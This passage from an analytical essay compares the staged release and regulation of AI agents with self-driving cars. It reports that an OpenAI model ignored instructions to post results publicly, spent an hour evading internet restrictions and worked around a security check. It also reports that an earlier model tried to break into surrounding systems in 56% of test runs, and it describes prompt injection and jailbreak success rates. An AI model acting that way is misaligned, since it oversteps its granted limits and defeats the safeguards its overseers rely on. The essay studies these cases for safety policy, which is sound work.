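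Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether the supervisor catches them. A supervisor who misses several in a row could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also recommend limits on long sessions (which Uber introduced for its drivers after the Tempe crash), regular practice without the agent, and assigning approval to people who don't benefit when the work goes through. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

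## Where AI agents differ from cars

People who supervise agents can stop paying attention, much as drivers do, but agents differ from cars in other ways. A car does one job in places that people can map, and its failures usually cause visible damage. Some of the differences make early release safer for agents than it was for cars, while others make early release harder to learn from.

### Cummings's comparison

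The main published comparison of self-driving cars and language models is *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article by Missy Cummings, the automation researcher who criticised Tesla's 2021 beta. She had since worked as a senior safety adviser at NHTSA. She drew five lessons in the article, and she offers the same lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker" in a set of slides, *Deploying AI*.

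| Lesson | Her example from cars | Does it hold for agents in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors move from the driver to the people who write the software | A driverless Pony.ai car hit a sign in 2021 | Yes |
| Failures are hard to predict | Cars of many makes brake hard for no obvious reason | Yes |
| Statistical guesses can't replace judgment under uncertainty | A Cruise taxi stopped halfway through a left turn, in front of an oncoming car | Partly, since agents can ask for help |
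| Maintenance matters as much as creation | A Cruise taxi misjudged where an articulated bus ended and ran into it | Yes, though agents can look up new facts |
| Failures affect the wider system | About 20 Cruise cars lost their connection and jammed a street | Yes |

Her best-known line, "a language model may give you nonsense, a self-driving car can kill you," has held up least well. An agent can act on its nonsense by deleting records or sending money. The contrast was too sharp even for chatbots, since a later study of AI incidents included some in which conversations with them led to self-harm or dangerous medical decisions.

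Cummings also wrote that language models "simply cannot cope with a lack of information". That is too strong now that agents such as Claude Code stop to ask questions. She thought a model could learn about something new only once it appeared often enough in the training data. An agent with a browser can read about it the same day, though browsing also exposes it to prompt injection. She also doubted that driverless cars would be safer than people, but IIHS has since found a much lower crash rate for Waymo.

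Her policy advice has held up better than her technical claims. She opposed a ban or a pause, and thought testing, mostly in the real world, was the key to reducing errors. But she wanted regulators to set operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits for them, which is much harder to do for an agent than for a self-driving taxi.

### Agents have no map

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators usually test and certify a self-driving vehicle for the one activity it performs, while agents are general-purpose. The user chooses the goal and the agent chooses the means, so limiting the goal doesn't limit the agent's actions. For example, an agent asked to tidy up duplicate invoices might delete the originals and email the suppliers.

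Waymo could begin in Chandler because the city's wide, dry streets are easier to drive on and its boundaries were clear. Nobody has an equivalent map of office work that shows which tasks are easy for an agent and which of those are close to dangerous ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same problem in the European Union's AI Act, which rests on the tacit assumption that developers can clearly define a system's limits at deployment and that its risks then stay fairly stable.

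A developer can't easily choose a safe place to start, which counts against releasing agents early. But a company can give an agent a copy of its database, or an account that can't make payments, far more cheaply than anyone could build a spare city for testing cars. These safeguards are useful as long as the agent stays within them.

### Capabilities grow faster than regulators react

A better driving system still only drives, but a better agent may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't do at all, and the change can come quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. By 1 September it had placed another, GPT-6 Astra, at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit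 them without a person guiding each step.

That took about seven months. NHTSA took 17 months just to move its inquiry into Tesla's cameras from the first stage to the second. Regulators working at that pace would miss several generations of agents.

Rapid progress in AI is also an argument for releasing agents early. If dangerous agents are only months away, people have little time to learn from weak ones, and a developer that waits may miss the chance. The strength of this argument depends on whether lessons from weak agents still apply to strong ones.

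### What OpenAI's long-running model showed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unusually direct test of that assumption. In spring 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of people inside the company access to a new general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also did things that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not caught.

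In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to report its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour getting past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. In another case, the model looked for other systems' private solutions to its problem and worked around a security check that blocked it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that checked actions one at a time could miss their combined effect.

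OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

Engineers then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

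OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", since no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. The case supports that conclusion, because real use revealed faults that testing had missed, few people had access, and the company could switch the model off. But OpenAI doesn't say how many actions were caught or missed, and the replay mostly shows that the safeguards work on failures like those they were built for.

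The same account also contains evidence against OpenAI's reading. When earlier models met a restriction, they "would simply stop and return to the user". In the contest, earlier models gave up on the public posting. OpenAI had released a long series of agents by then without discovering this failure, because it depended on a persistence that the weaker models lacked. Those models stopped at restrictions partly because they were less able, which a developer could easily have mistaken for obedience.

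So the specific lesson didn't come from weaker systems, but some of the general ones probably did, such as limiting access at first and being able to withdraw it. This makes the case better evidence for staged access to each new model than for releasing weak agents widely. People working at OpenAI found the faults, which millions of customers using earlier agents had not.

Once a developer knows about a fault, it may be able to prevent that fault in later models. In summer 2026, agents under test also reached outside systems without permission, and OpenAI used what it learned to design further tests. One of these gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra is much more capable of such attacks, so this is evidence that training can remove a known fault from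 a stronger model. But OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and they can't reveal faults that first appear in Astra.

### One failure, many users

Seven Waymo cars drove into the same freeway closure because they shared the same software. AI agents can share faults across companies too, because competing firms often build them on the same few models. One fault can therefore appear in a bank and a hospital on the same day. Reed and colleagues worry particularly about finance, where agents trained on similar data might all sell at once without anyone coordinating them. A failure at one large cloud or model provider could also stop many firms' agents together.

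However, shared software also makes faults easier to fix. Waymo could tighten its limits for the whole fleet in a day, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer. The developer can't do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

The risk of deliberate attack is a clearer argument against early release. Few people try to make a particular car crash, so its past crash rate is a fair guide to its future rate if conditions stay similar. Suppose an agent misreads one web page in 10,000 as an instruction from its user. This would rarely matter in ordinary browsing, but an attacker who learns what such a page looks like can put copies in front of thousands of agents.

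Attackers also have little reason to target an agent that can't do much or reach anything valuable. A year with few incidents involving a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of what will happen once the agent can make payments.

### Undoing harm and noticing it

Most of what agents do is easier to undo than a fatal crash like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg, since a programmer can restore a file or discard bad code. Anthropic estimated that fewer than 1% of the actions by other developers' agents were irreversible. That estimate supports early release, and is probably the strongest reason to think that agents can fail with less harm than cars.

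Information is an exception. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result its model had posted on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it, and six record-setting entries in a row cited it. When another company ran one of Anthropic's models on the contest, the model found the result and used it too. This leak only helped people train a small model faster, but a leaked password or medical file would have been just as impossible to recall.

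People also can't undo harm they haven't noticed. A car crash leaves wreckage, usually has witnesses, and often leads to a police report. An agent that copies a customer list to the wrong place may leave everything looking normal, and the harm might surface months later in another company's systems, if at all.

In principle, agents could be easier to investigate than cars, because software can log every command they run. But the developer or the user holds the log, and Reed and colleagues describe an incentive for companies to monitor their agents less. Close monitoring creates evidence that a company knew about a problem, which regulators can use against it, while a company that monitors little can claim ignorance.

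*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines 1,213 harmful incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue based on published reports. Perez had two AI models classify each incident and settled disputed cases by rules he had fixed in advance. Only 120 incidents involved systems that acted over several steps with limited supervision, a category that included self-driving cars and robots. In 30 of these, nobody stopped the system because the technical means to do so didn't exist. Fifteen of the 30 involved vehicles and six involved software agents.

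This doesn't mean that software agents rarely cause harm, since they are newer and the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Perez also warns that the classification by autonomy was the least reliable part of the coding. Still, anyone who studied public incidents to learn about agents would learn mostly about cars.

### No miles and no average driver

IIHS could compare Waymo with human drivers per mile driven, but AI agents have no agreed equivalent of the mile. A thousand actions might mean reading a thousand files or making a thousand payments, so a failure rate per action means little without a record of what the actions were and what was at stake.

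There is no average driver either. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act can ask for the safety of a "careful and competent" human driver because people broadly agree on what that is. For most office work, Reed and colleagues note, no agreed measure of human performance exists. They suggest that regulators should for now require an agent to do at least as well as a person would in the same situation, with people in that profession as judges. In their view, firms already accept that an employee might go rogue and will have to accept the same of agents. (Microsoft funds the research project behind the paper, though the views are the researchers' own.)

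The standard is workable for a single decision but too weak for a whole system, because employees don't usually all make the same mistake at the same time. An agent that errs as often as a person could still do more damage if thousands of copies err together. For the same reason, actions by copies of one agent are not the independent trials that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires.

### Limiting agents by user, tool, permission and task

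Without a map, a developer has to stage an agent's release in other ways, such as restricting who uses the agent, which tools it has, what it may do without asking, and which tasks it accepts.

| Limit | Example | Nearest driving counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Only vetted security teams get access | Waymo's employee-only rides | A vetted user can still have a faulty agent |
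| Tool | The agent can read email but can't send it | A cap on the car's speed | One powerful tool, such as a command line, can replace many others |
| Permission | The agent must ask before it pays anyone | A driver who confirms each lane change | People approve requests without reading them |
| Task | The agent refuses to develop cyberattacks | A ban on freeways | Software has to judge what the task really is |

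OpenAI used several of these limits for Astra in September 2026. It planned to release the model broadly, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI planned to then widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. Accounts it considers higher-risk get a version that refuses more requests. A monitor can also pause a task that looks unauthorised, and some users can then review the action and continue.

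This is staged expansion, and OpenAI had done something similar before. In April 2026 it widened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reported. OpenAI had said it would adjust the programme's rules based on what it learned from early participants.

The boundary itself is much less definite than Waymo's. A car can measure where it is, and a street is either inside the service area or outside it. The same request to find a flaw in a program may come from the company that wrote it or from a thief, and the words may be identical. OpenAI therefore has to judge people and their intentions, and some of those people will lie. (Waymo's limits had a milder version of this weakness when its cars couldn't recognise closed freeway lanes.)

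In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further filters and account checks behind the refusals. But a limit that stops most attempts is still weaker against a person than against road conditions, because a person can keep trying.

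Restricting who can use a model also addresses only one of the two dangers that OpenAI identifies. It keeps a capable model away from criminals, but it doesn't stop a model from taking unauthorised actions while working for an honest customer, who may even have a version that refuses fewer requests. Monitoring and limits on tools and permissions matter more for this second danger.

Limiting the release to a small group of users also doesn't make the work easier. Astra's testers start with the hardest work, as the first customers in Tesla's city-street beta did, although Astra's testers are professionals and OpenAI can cut off their access. A closer equivalent to the testing in Chandler would be to have them first use the model on copies of their systems that are disconnected from any real system.

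### Who could order an agent withdrawn

No American body has an AI-specific power that matches NHTSA's recall authority or the California DMV's control of permits. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. None of the American ones lets anyone halt a system already running.

The US government did get two models withdrawn in June 2026, though indirectly. It used export-control powers to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order on 12 June and disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, but Anthropic had no way to separate its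 users by nationality.

Access returned in stages and was complete on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the safeguard bypass that had worried the government. So officials could act far faster than NHTSA usually does. But they used a tool for controlling what foreigners can obtain, which would be an odd basis for withdrawing an agent that deletes Americans' files. The government has not published the order or its legal basis, so other developers can't tell what would trigger another order.

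The European Union has more suitable powers, spread across several bodies. Its AI Act doesn't define "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system. Three kinds of actor could then stop one:

- **The organisation using it** must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous.
- **National authorities** can make a company withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules. If a high-risk system follows the rules but is still dangerous, they can require the company to remove the danger.
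- **The European Commission** can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine one that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duty on users is weaker than it looks. The EU is still phasing in its rules for high-risk systems, and many agents won't count as high-risk. Reed and colleagues add that users often lack the information to recognise a danger, because the developer built the model and another company may have adapted it. They propose continuous official oversight, possibly with authority to suspend an agent when monitoring reveals serious problems, but regulators do not yet have such a system.

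The Commission has power over the model that many agents share. Withdrawing the model over a fault in one kind of task would stop its use for every other task too, so restricting it may prove more useful. California took Waymo's cars off freeways but left them on city streets. A regulator would need a similarly clear line between an agent's tasks to restrict a model in this way.

Regulators can sometimes use older laws as well. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT over its handling of personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built with improperly collected data, although it relies on their sworn statements that the models are gone. From 9 December 2026, people harmed by defective software newly placed on the EU market will be able to claim compensation without proving fault, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*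 (2026). Like the Benavides verdict, this liability may make developers more careful, but it doesn't stop a system from running.

Perez also found that AI laws include little on how a withdrawn system may return. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes and before investigators had settled on a cause. It let the planes fly again 20 months later, but each one first needed a specified set of repairs. Anthropic's models came back in 19 days, with no published standard to meet.
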